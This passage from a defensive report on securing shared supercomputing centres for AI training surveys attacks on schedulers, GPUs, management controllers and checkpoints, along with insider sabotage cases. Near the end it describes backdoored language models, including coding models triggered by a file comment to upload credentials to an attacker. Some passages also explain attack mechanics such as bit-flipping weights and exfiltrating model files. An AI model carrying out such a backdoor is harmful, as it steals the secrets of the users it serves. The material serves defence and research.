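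*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Slingshot, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) network that many leading supercomputers use, checks a process's identity only once. The check happens when the process requests an endpoint, a set of queues through which it passes data to the network card. The card's kernel driver compares the process's user and group numbers with a list of permitted members. After that, the process writes to the queues directly, bypassing the kernel.

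Ordinary training jobs don't encrypt the gradients they send between accelerators because encryption would slow them down. A model with 7 billion weights has 14 gigabytes of gradients at 16 bits each. With a common averaging method, each copy of the model sends nearly twice that, about 28 gigabytes, at every step. This takes just over a second at Slingshot's 200 gigabits per second. Encrypting the data first on a processor core, at an assumed 5 gigabytes per second, would take 5.6 seconds. The data would also have to pass through the processor, whereas it can now go straight from the accelerator to the network card. Friese and colleagues mention a research design, sRDMA, that encrypts this kind of traffic on programmable network cards, but ordinary training jobs don't use it.

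Anyone who could read the gradients sent between nodes during training could learn about the training data as well as the model's progress. Researchers have reconstructed training images from gradients, at least for small batches. An attacker who could alter this traffic could also change the model without modifying any files.

### Open ports and Ray dashboards

If the centre has no firewall between compute nodes, one user's job can connect to the meeting port of another user's training job without breaking into anything. Choosing an unusual port number helps only until someone scans for it.

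Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, shows the danger of outsiders finding such a port. Its dashboard displays running jobs and accepts new ones, and for years it required no password. Anyone who could open it could run commands on the whole cluster. The problem is publicly listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, disputed that it was a flaw, because its documentation says to run Ray only inside a controlled network.

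In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray servers on the internet since at least September 2023. The attackers could collect database passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens for AI services, and they installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used captured clusters to find further victims and spread the attack automatically. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, all of them possible targets but not necessarily compromised. That same month, Ray added token authentication in version 2.52, which users initially had to turn on.

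Compute nodes in a scientific centre seldom have public addresses, so a Ray dashboard there usually can't be reached from the internet, but other users of the centre often can reach it. The dashboard normally listens only on the loopback address, which a machine uses to connect to itself. That keeps other people out on a laptop, but everyone logged in to a shared node can connect to the node's loopback address. A researcher who opens a tunnel on a login node to view her dashboard may also open it to everyone else on that node. Centres should therefore require Ray's token even for dashboards that look private, and should also require authentication for notebooks and experiment trackers that can run code.

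Two users whose jobs share a compute node also share its temporary directories and kernel. As on a login node, they may see each other's commands, including any passwords typed in them. Administrators can hide other users' processes with the `hidepid` mount option, which adds almost no overhead but can interfere with some monitoring tools.

Containers can weaken the interconnect's single identity check. Friese and colleagues point out that a user may be administrator inside a container and can then switch to any user ID there. A Slingshot driver that relies on those IDs would let that user impersonate anyone. Kubernetes, the standard program for running containers in commercial clouds, runs all containers under one account, so the driver can't distinguish their owners.

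### Flaws that give a user an administrator's powers

A flaw in the software that identifies users can defeat every control that relies on it. Most Slurm installations identify users with a service called MUNGE. When a user submits a job, MUNGE on the submitting machine issues a credential naming her account, and MUNGE on the scheduler's machine verifies it. Both use the same secret key, which every node in the cluster holds.

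On 10 February 2026, MUNGE's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-25506, in versions 0.5 to 0.5.17. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that supports shared research computing in the United States, any local user could send the service a malformed message to make it leak the key, then forge credentials for any account, including root, the Linux administrator account. In *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, Wickberg (2026) told Slurm users to treat it like a flaw that gives any local user root access.

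EGI SVG (2026), which handles software vulnerabilities for a European federation of research computing sites, rated the risk critical, noted that a working exploit existed and warned that sites failing to act risked suspension. Version 0.5.18 fixed the flaw, but Red Hat did not release its update until 19 February, according to OSV's *RHSA-2026:2949* (2026). Some sites compiled the new version themselves instead of waiting for a package.

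Slurm also has its own authentication, which did not have the flaw. But SchedMD, which develops Slurm, advised against switching to it as an emergency measure, because a cluster can't safely change its authentication while jobs are running. A centre whose jobs last for days would have had to stop all of them.

A stolen key still works after a MUNGE update, so a centre that can't rule out an earlier theft also has to replace the key on every node. Nodes that still have the old key can't authenticate to the rest.

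A 2025 flaw in Slurm itself, CVE-2025-43904, let coordinators, who manage a single group's allocation, promote a user to Slurm administrator. An attacker needed a far more trusted account than for the MUNGE flaw, since ordinary users aren't coordinators. But centres often give the role to people in research groups, who may not guard their accounts as carefully as the centre's own staff do.

Kernel flaws are harder to avoid because every job on a node uses the kernel. CVE-2024-1086, a memory error in Linux's packet filter, let an ordinary user become root. Developers fixed it in January 2024, yet in October 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed it as a flaw that ransomware groups were using. The public exploit needed a Linux feature called unprivileged user namespaces, so administrators who couldn't update at once could turn that feature off. Doing so can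 disrupt work on a supercomputer, because Apptainer and Podman use the feature to run containers without administrator rights.

A user who becomes root on one compute node can usually read its MUNGE key and use it to pose as any user to the scheduler, so a flaw on one node may compromise the cluster. Centres therefore need to install kernel fixes quickly, even on nodes that run only one user's job at a time. They can drain nodes in groups and restart each node when its current job finishes, but a job that runs for a week can delay the fix on its nodes by up to a week.

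### Data left in an accelerator

The kernel clears ordinary memory before giving it to another program, but accelerators have their own memory and drivers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a later user may find remnants of sensitive data if nobody clears a GPU properly after a job. They don't say how often this happens. A centre can test its own machines by filling a GPU's memory with a known pattern under one account, then looking for it under another.

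*LeftoverLocals*, which Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf published in January 2024, shows that data left in GPU memory can leak even while a job is running. They studied the small, fast memory that GPU programs use for intermediate results. On GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read what another had left there. On one AMD card, a language model with 7 billion parameters leaked about 181 megabytes per query, enough for a program running alongside it to reconstruct the answer accurately. They did not find the leak on NVIDIA's GPUs. AMD planned a mode that clears this memory between programs and stops them from running side by side, but administrators have to enable it.

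Clearing a GPU when a job ends protects the next user in the queue, but it would not have stopped that attack, because the listening program ran at the same time as the model.

### Changing a model by flipping one bit

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a row of cells. Rapidly accessing one row many times drains charge from nearby rows, and a bit there may flip before the chip next refreshes it. A program that does this deliberately can change memory it has no permission to write. This attack, called Rowhammer, has existed for ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

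*GPUHammer* (2025) extended the Rowhammer attack to NVIDIA's GPUs. The researchers flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 accesses to a single row between refreshes. They then attacked image classifiers in PyTorch, assuming that the attacker and victim took turns on one card, that error correction was off, and that the memory manager gave freed memory straight to the next program. They made 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour, and reported the most damaging result.

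| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the exponent | After a flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

The test images belonged to 1,000 classes, so the damaged models did no better than random guessing. The two columns on the right differ because of how computers store 16-bit numbers. Five bits hold an exponent that sets the number's scale, and ten hold a fraction that sets its exact value. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the number by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculations that use it. Flipping a bit in the fraction barely changes the weight.

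The attack took an average of eight attempts to reduce the models' accuracy by more than 99%. It did not do comparable damage to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the bit flips landed on the top exponent bit. The researchers expected to find such a flip with more searching.

The owner of a classifier this badly damaged would soon notice, and a training run would probably show a sudden jump in error. The owner could reload the weights and lose some hours of work. A smaller change would be harder to notice, but the experiment did not show that an attacker could use a bit flip to steer a model towards a chosen answer.

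### When error correction fails

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory can correct a flipped bit. On the A6000, *GPUHammer* found that ECC used 6.5% of the memory, reduced bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. ECC stopped the attack, and NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got around ECC by producing many more bit flips. Memory chips detect rows that a program accesses too often and refresh their neighbours early, so an attack also accesses decoy rows to divert this defence. Earlier attacks spent as much effort on decoys as on the rows that caused the flips. GPUThor concentrated on the rows that caused the flips, and on four workstation cards with ECC off it flipped 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with about 16 for *GPUHammer*.

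The cards' ECC probably works on blocks of 16 bytes. It can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. If three bits flip, it can "correct" the wrong bit and leave the data corrupted with no warning. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused a detected but unrepairable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error killed every program on the GPU and required a reset. The researchers calculate that if a reset takes 18 minutes, an attacker could keep a machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

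They also used the flips to become root on the host. A GPU has page tables, which record what memory each program may use, and a flip in the right place lets a program edit its own entries. After the card detects a double error, programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for the attack. The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. An IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits what host memory a device can reach, and the version that relied on double errors worked only with it off. One triple error let the researchers become root even with it on.

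A user who becomes root is a risk even at centres that give each user a whole node. He has no neighbour on the node to attack, but he could take the MUNGE key or leave something behind for the next user.

The attack has so far worked only on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on seven other card types, including the A30, which uses stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as large AI accelerators do. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA also saw no flips on cards with HBM2e. The error correction on the A100, a common data-centre card, could in principle fail in the same way, but nobody has yet produced the necessary flips on that card. A centre's main training machine is therefore probably not exposed to this version of the attack, but older workstation cards used for visualisation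 or teaching may be.

In a notice of 25 August, OSG (2026) told its sites to list their GPU models and memory types, starting with shared systems. It passed on NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC and the IOMMU and to watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, in which the card retires a faulty row. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem. Monitoring also has gaps, because the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a triple error doesn't trigger remapping.

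### Leaks through timing

Two programs on one GPU can affect each other's speed even if neither can read the other's memory. Lin and colleagues cite several studies that exploit this. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei and colleagues inferred a neural network's structure from delays in a spying program that took turns on the GPU with the victim program. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) and *NVBleed* (2025) extended such attacks to programs on different GPUs in one machine, through caches and the links between the GPUs.

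These attacks mostly reveal what kind of model a user is running, which is rarely a secret in open research. They matter more to a company running a private model at the centre. The attacker has to share a GPU or a node with the victim while the victim's program is running, so keeping other users off the node prevents them.

### Controllers beneath the operating system

Most servers contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators manage the server remotely and runs even when the server is off. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a BMC login gives access to the server's screen, keyboard, power switch, startup disk and firmware. An attacker with that login can start the server from their own software, and may keep access even after the operating system is reinstalled.

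BMC software has a poor record. CVE-2024-54085 became the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to Eclypsium's *BTS #54*. NVIDIA's own testers found that one controller's firmware stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypt them. At the 2026 Black Hat conference, Moore disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from several makers, including HPE, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

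Some owners also connect these controllers to the internet. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports a scan that found 36,872 of them using IPMI, an old management protocol. About two-thirds would send a scrambled form of a password to anyone who asked, and an attacker can then try to guess the original offline. The weakness is in the protocol, so centres should turn IPMI off where possible and otherwise use long passwords.

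Network cards can pose a similar danger. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system. It takes over networking and security work from the server, and can read and write the server's memory directly. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker who controlled a DPU could alter a model's weights in memory while the model was answering questions. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, one altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The change took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

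The attacker needed access to a network that reaches the DPU or BMC, and some security settings had to be off. NVIDIA, which made the platform, replied that the attack involved nothing the industry didn't already know and that strong memory access protections can block it. Two outside experts found the work credible, and one, Joe FitzPatrick, called it fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access. So the demonstration is better evidence of what an attacker can do through a badly configured network card than of a new kind of flaw.

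NVIDIA argues for putting security controls on its BlueField DPU because, it says, attackers who take over a server can't tamper with the rules the DPU enforces. That may be true, but a compromised DPU can also be used to attack the server. In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes bypassing the startup checks on a BlueField-3 and then reaching the server's memory from it. A centre that uses DPUs has to update and monitor them as carefully as the servers they protect, and keep the IOMMU on.

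### Exposed GPU monitoring

Many centres monitor how hot and how busy their GPUs are with NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a program that publishes these figures over the network. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing them on the internet without requiring a password. Over four scans between March and May, these servers exposed data on more than 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million.

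About a quarter of the servers also exposed a debugging page. Enough simultaneous requests to this page could use up the program's memory and crash it, leaving administrators without GPU monitoring and possibly slowing the jobs on that server. NVIDIA rated the severity of this flaw, CVE-2026-47483, at 8.2 out of 10. Version 4.8.2 fixes it, and recent versions disable the debugging page by default.

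Lava covered only access from the internet, but a centre has to consider its own users too. If a job on one node can read the monitoring page on another, the job's owner can see when a competing group trains and how heavily it uses its GPUs. A firewall rule that admits only the central monitoring server prevents this without affecting any job.

### What each control costs

No single control covers all these routes. The table leaves out attacks by the victim's own software, because a malicious library running under the researcher's account already has the same access as her job.

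| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-node allocation | Neighbours on the same node, including most GPU leaks | Network access from other nodes; a user who becomes root | Idle processors and GPUs when jobs are small |
| Per-user firewall | Other users' connections to training ports and dashboards | Direct memory transfers over the interconnect | A check when each connection opens |
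| Per-job Slingshot partition | Traffic between jobs on the interconnect | Ordinary network ports | No measurable loss of speed in tests |
| Clearing memory between jobs | Remnants that the next user could read | Leaks while both programs run | Probably seconds per job |
| Hardware partitioning of a GPU | Rowhammer between users and most direct interference | Some timing channels | Fixed slices that may not fit the job |
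| Separate management network | Users' direct access to controllers | Attacks through a compromised controller | Extra switches, cables and administration |

**Whole-node allocation** wastes no GPUs on a job like the researcher's, which uses every GPU on its 64 nodes, but it is wasteful for small jobs. On nodes with four GPUs, a hundred one-hour jobs that each need one GPU would reserve 400 GPU-hours and use only 100. Slurm can instead reserve a node for one user and let several of that user's jobs share it, which avoids much of the waste when people submit small jobs in batches.

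**Per-user firewalls** restrict access to the unguarded meeting port. Andrew Prout and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory described one in 2016. When a program tries to open a connection, the firewall checks which accounts own the programs at both ends. It allows the connection if the accounts match, or if the receiving program's owner has opened it to a group that includes the other user. Researchers can therefore keep using software that has no passwords of its own.

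The firewall checks each connection only when it opens. Even if all 256 copies in the example connected to one another, it would make 32,640 checks at the start and none during training. It can't inspect transfers that bypass the kernel, but many programs set these up over an ordinary connection, which it can block. The centre also has to maintain the firewall software, and a fault in it could stop jobs from starting because every new connection depends on it.

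**Slingshot partitions** cover the transfers that the firewall can't inspect. Each job gets a virtual network number. If the centre has turned on strict enforcement, the switches pass a packet only between network cards that have permission to use that number. Slurm can set this up when a job starts. To make it work for containers in Kubernetes, Friese and colleagues identify a container by its network namespace, which a user inside the container can't change. In their tests on two nodes, speed and delay differed by no more than 1%, which they attribute to normal variation. The median wait for a job to start rose by 1.6% in one test and 3.5% in another.

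A large training run uses far more than two nodes, so these figures don't show what happens at scale. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, have since installed the system on part of Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. They had to modify the network driver and its libraries, and they still want to make the separate parts simpler to operate. For most centres, the partitions that Slurm already creates are the easier choice.

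Clearing a GPU's memory should take little time. A GPU that writes 2,000 gigabytes per second could overwrite 80 gigabytes in 0.04 seconds, so most of the delay would come from starting the clearing program or resetting the card. The same program can stop leftover processes and delete files from the node's temporary directories and local disks. If the program fails, the node should stay out of the queue until somebody has checked it.

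**Hardware partitioning** lets several users share a GPU with less risk than taking turns. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU, gives each user a separate part of the processor and memory. *GPUHammer* notes that this prevents one user from using its attack on another, because their data is no longer in the same memory bank. But in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang and colleagues found that the partitions still shared a cache of address translations, which two cooperating programs could use to pass messages. The A6000 doesn't support Multi-Instance GPU, so centres that use it should give each user a whole card.

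A **separate management network** keeps BMCs, DPU controls and monitoring away from users' programs. Some servers let the BMC share a network port with the host, which undoes this separation, so staff need to check the setting on each model they buy. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that flaws in the controllers may let attackers cross from one network to another. An attacker with root access on a compute node can often send commands to its BMC from inside the node and may then reach the management network through it. If the switches let each controller communicate only with the administrators' machines, the attacker can't use that BMC to reach the other nodes' controllers.

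## Protecting checkpoints and finished weights

A training run can last for weeks, and one failed node usually stops the whole job. The training program saves a checkpoint at regular intervals so that the job can restart from the latest one. The weights in the last checkpoint become the finished model. Anyone who can read these files can steal the model, and anyone who can change them can alter it without touching the training data or the code.

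### What a checkpoint holds

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, which keeps two running averages for each weight, usually at four bytes each. The training program also tends to keep a precise four-byte copy of each weight beside the two-byte copy it computes with. At 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 980 gigabytes, while the finished model takes up only 140.

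Besides the weights, a checkpoint records the step number, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the training data. An attacker who changed only that position could make the model train twice on some examples and never on others, without changing any weights in the file. If the checkpoint is a pickle file, an attacker can also insert code that runs when the job loads it.

Saving more often takes more time but loses less work in a failure. A common rule sets the interval at √(2 × *write time* × *average time between failures*). When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If a checkpoint takes a minute to write, the rule gives an interval of about 19 minutes. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job on 256 GPUs would fail about once in eight days and should save every two and a half hours.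 That still produces about 65 checkpoints a week, or 64 terabytes if the group keeps them all.

Home directories are far too small for checkpoints, so jobs write them to the project's directory on the parallel filesystem. Colleagues need access to test the model or resume the run. On many Linux systems, every account can read a new file by default unless the permissions on a directory above it prevent this. Research groups often let all members write to the directory, as they do with shared datasets, and the group may include visitors and people who left last year.

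### Sabotage by insiders

In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern whom it accused of sabotaging model training. It confirmed the dismissal that October, according to Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). It denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models, and called rumours about 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance alleged in its lawsuit that the tampering took place in June and July 2024 and interfered with one research initiative.

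A Beijing court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The intern admits that he used a program about five times in ten days to stop or freeze another intern's jobs. He says he objected to how that intern treated others, and denies affecting anyone else's research.

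In a document that circulated in October 2026, former colleagues allege much more, including sabotage of two projects over more than four months. An earlier open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, alleges that he modified colleagues' checkpoints and trained weights. Neither he nor ByteDance had answered the new claims when ifeng published its report.

If the colleagues are right, the case shows how long sabotage can pass for a technical fault. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reports that one of them first suspected the filesystem, because his project kept its model data on the group's shared storage. Training recovered after he re-downloaded the original weights and locked the permissions. The other team spent about two months on unexplained failures before somebody found altered PyTorch files in one machine's container. Version control on the project's own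 code would not have shown the change, because the files belonged to an installed library.

A second case in Beijing ended in a criminal conviction. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) reports that a technology company told an engineer's department to move its files to another cluster and stop using the old one, but his old login still worked. In September 2024 he used it, with administrator rights, to delete another department's directory. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space for an outside job. Staff noticed after 17 hours, by which time 89 terabytes of training data and models were gone. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, and an appeal court upheld the sentence.

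### Telling tampering from a faulty chip

When a model stops learning or its error suddenly jumps, the cause is usually innocent, such as a badly chosen setting. Tampering can produce the same symptoms, as can silent data corruption, in which a processor miscalculates without reporting an error. A faulty chip normally affects one node and its errors aren't targeted, whereas a saboteur can choose which numbers to change, spread the changes across nodes and adapt them as colleagues investigate.

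Corruption of this kind is common enough to matter in large runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during those 54 days, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Ma, Pei and colleagues cite both figures in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). They trained identical models on a healthy node and on each of 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests.

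Three of the faulty nodes made no errors in the first experiment, while the worst got nearly 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. Within a single step, the errors changed the gradients by about 5% at most. Over a longer run, the models' training error stayed close to normal, but their weights drifted away from those on the healthy node. During fine-tuning, some nodes caused sudden jumps in training error, which in some cases ruined the model.

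Some of these nodes were healthy when they entered service, so testing new hardware is not enough. An error's size is also a poor predictor of the damage it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm.

Staff can narrow down the cause by hashing each checkpoint when the job writes it and again when a job reads it, and by recomputing a training step on different nodes.

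| Do the two hashes match? | Does the repeated step match the original? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed yet | A person, a program or a storage fault changed the file |
| Yes | No, and the difference follows one node | A faulty chip, or altered software on that node |
| Yes | Yes, on every node | A bad setting or bad data, or tampering that all the nodes share |

The job should compute the first hash from the data in memory as it writes the file, and store that hash where the group can't edit it. If 256 processes share a 980-gigabyte checkpoint equally, each hashes 3.8 gigabytes, which takes about two seconds at 2 gigabytes per second. As with datasets, the hash can't reveal problems that arose before the file was written, such as a chip's calculation error or a change made by a malicious library inside the job.

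Recomputing a step can catch these errors. Repeating one ten-second step every two and a half hours adds about 0.1% to the run time, plus the time to reload the checkpoint. If one node gives a different result, staff can restart it from a clean software image and repeat the step. The restart should remove any altered software, but a faulty chip will still make mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that errors often came in bursts with long gaps between them, so one correct result doesn't show that a chip is sound, and staff need to stress-test it for hours.

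The comparison works only if a healthy machine gives exactly the same answer each time. GPUs often don't, because they may add the same numbers in a different order and round the result differently. Ma and colleagues used a compiler that fixes the order, and PyTorch has a setting for this that can slow training. The job must also repeat the same examples. Huxiu reports that ByteDance's former team alleges somebody made the order of examples depend on the clock, which would have made an exact replay impossible. Saving the list of examples used at each step protects against this.

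### How quickly weights can leave

A thief needs only the weights, not the whole checkpoint. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the weights are 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a computing centre, the thief could copy them out in 112 seconds. At 100 megabits per second, copying them would take just over three hours.

A cap on outbound traffic thus increases the transfer time from two minutes to three hours, which is of little use unless somebody responds to an alert within that time, including at night and on weekends. A thief can also work around the cap by shrinking the file or sending it slowly. Quantising the weights from 16 bits to four cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. Sending the unquantised copy at 1 megabit per second, a rate that would set off few alarms, takes 13 days.

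The same cap would also severely slow legitimate research transfers. A climate group that sends 100 terabytes of simulation results to its partners needs 22 hours at 10 gigabits per second, but three months at 100 megabits per second. A centre can't distinguish such a transfer from the theft of model weights by traffic volume, since both are large encrypted transfers out of a project directory. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways only as an option for some high-security data centres.

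A shared centre can cap direct connections from login and compute nodes, and let bulk data leave only through its transfer nodes, where each project has a list of approved destinations and a daily allowance. A climate group can then have a large allowance, and a project with confidential weights a small one. These limits don't protect weights that are already public. Someone also has to set and revise them, and researchers with new collaborators will have to wait for approval.

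### Choosing controls

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish the ability to read a model's weights from the ability to change them. Few controls protect against both, and deletion is a third problem.

| Control | Copying | Changing | Deleting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict default permissions | Stops other accounts | Stops other accounts | Stops other accounts | Colleagues have to ask for access |
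| Signed manifest | No effect | Reveals it | Reveals it | A signing key to protect |
| Write-once storage | No effect | Prevents it | Prevents it for a set time | Storage that nobody can free early |
| Encryption with the project's own key | Makes the copy useless without the key | Reveals it, in suitable modes | No effect | A lost key means lost work |
| Rate-limited gateway | Slows it | No effect | No effect | Slow transfers for everyone it covers |
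| Second person approves release | Stops one person using the official route | Helps if the approver checks the hash | No effect | Delay |

Strict permissions should come first because they take almost no effort to set up. A centre can make new files private to their owner and give each project one directory for results it wants to share, which colleagues can read but not change. These permissions would not have saved the 89 terabytes in Beijing, because the engineer had administrator rights, but closing his account on the day his department moved would have.

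A signed manifest lists every file in a checkpoint with its hash. It should also include the run name and step number. Otherwise an attacker could replace a new checkpoint with an old one, and the old one's signature would still be valid. A separate service should hold the signing key, since malicious code in the job could use any key the job can read.

Write-once storage prevents users, including a file's owner, from changing or deleting the file until a chosen date. Locking the last three checkpoints and one from each day takes about 10 terabytes and leaves the group a clean copy to return to if it discovers tampering late, so it doesn't need to lock all 64 terabytes from a week of training. Storage administrators may still be able to override the lock, so few people should have that power.

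Many storage systems encrypt their disks, but this protects only against someone who steals a disk, because the system decrypts the data for any account with permission to read it. Encryption with a key that only the project holds also keeps out other users and the storage administrators. But the job needs that key while it runs, so an intruder with root access on a compute node can take it.

Requiring a second person to approve a release works only if the weights have no other way out. Watson and colleagues used Isambard-AI to test an environment for sensitive research whose compute nodes have no direct connection to the outside and receive requests through a proxy. A centre could put the approval step at such a proxy. The approver should use a separate device to log in, because the intruder in October's LiteLLM attack approved a release from a second engineer's account.

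### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing tries to protect data while a job is running, which ordinary encryption doesn't do. The processor starts a virtual machine whose memory the host can't read. The GPU opens an encrypted channel to that virtual machine and blocks the host from reading GPU memory. The processor and GPU then produce signed reports of the firmware and software they are running. The owner of the weights checks these reports, a step known as attestation, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights.

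A confidential virtual machine protects the weights from the centre's administrators, other users and an intruder with root access to the host. It doesn't protect them from code inside the virtual machine, so a malicious library there can still copy them. It is also vulnerable to someone with physical access to the server. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, showed that an attacker could put a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory and extract keys for forging attestation reports, which are meant to prove that a machine is protected. An unprotected machine could then pass as a protected one, even to someone checking its NVIDIA GPU.

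For a model that fits on one GPU, confidential mode slows output only slightly. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues measured language models on NVIDIA's H100 in 2025 and found that it reduced the rate of output by 4% to 8%, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs.

By contrast, when Jonghytun Lee and colleagues trained models on four protected GPUs, also in 2025, each step took eight times as long on average as without protection, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case. The design treats everything outside a GPU's own package as untrusted, so each GPU has to encrypt and authenticate every piece of gradient it sends and check every piece it receives. With the usual way of averaging gradients, this work grows with the number of GPUs.

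Newer hardware should reduce that penalty. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links between GPUs in a server, and in January 2026 the company announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend this protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. A job on 256 GPUs still has to use the interconnect, which is fast because network cards read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode is meant to block that kind of access, so unless the cards are also part of the protected system, the data has to take a slower route through the CPU.

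Confidential computing also faces administrative obstacles. Most centres run jobs directly on the host's operating system, so they would have to add virtual machines. All 64 nodes would have to pass attestation before the job could start, and so would any replacement for a failed node. For now, confidential computing suits a private model that runs on one server, or a small fine-tuning job. Watson and colleagues name it as a goal for hosting models on Isambard-AI.

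## Fine-tuning on sensitive data and borrowed models

Fine-tuning needs far less computing than training from scratch, so a centre hosts many small runs, often by people who have never trained a model before. Users usually start from somebody else's model and train it further on their own data, which may be confidential. The new model can inherit a backdoor from the original and memorise some of the confidential data.

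Most groups fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. For a table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA learns two thin tables, *A* (*d* × *r*) and *B* (*r* × *k*), and the adapted model uses *W* + *AB*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and the rank *r* is 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original table. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes of GPU memory with LoRA and 60 without it. Many projects can share one base model and keep only their own adapters, which are small enough to email.

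### What a "one-click" service takes over

*Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning service that CSCS is planning for small companies and research groups without supercomputing experience. A user would choose a base model from a catalogue, upload a dataset and start the run. The service would then submit a ready-made script to Slurm.

| Step | User's own Slurm job | Planned service |
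|---|---|---|
| Choosing a base model | User | CSCS selects the catalogue, and the user picks from it |
| Setting up libraries and the job script | User | CSCS |
| Choosing training settings | User | CSCS sets defaults, and the user can change a few |
| Supplying data that the user may lawfully use | User | User |
| Deciding who gets the result | User | User |

The service would spare inexperienced users the riskiest steps, such as installing packages and loading unknown models. But a bad library in a CSCS script would reach everyone who ran the script. The service should run each job under the account of the user who requested it. If it used one account that could read all the uploads, an intruder who took over that account could read every group's data.

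CSCS wants the default settings to be "safe-by-default", meaning that they shouldn't damage the model's general abilities, but these settings won't necessarily protect the training data. Conciatore and colleagues also warn of a "checkpoint explosion", in which teams save so many versions of a model that nobody knows which they can delete. If the training data is sensitive, each forgotten version may contain some of it.

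### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

No test on arrival reliably finds a backdoor, and further training may not remove one. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared. The behaviour survived safety training, especially in larger models.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested a case closer to that of a group using a borrowed model. They planted a backdoor in three coding models so that a certain comment in a file would make the model upload a credentials file to an attacker. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The table gives the percentage of 100 test cases in which the trigger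 worked.

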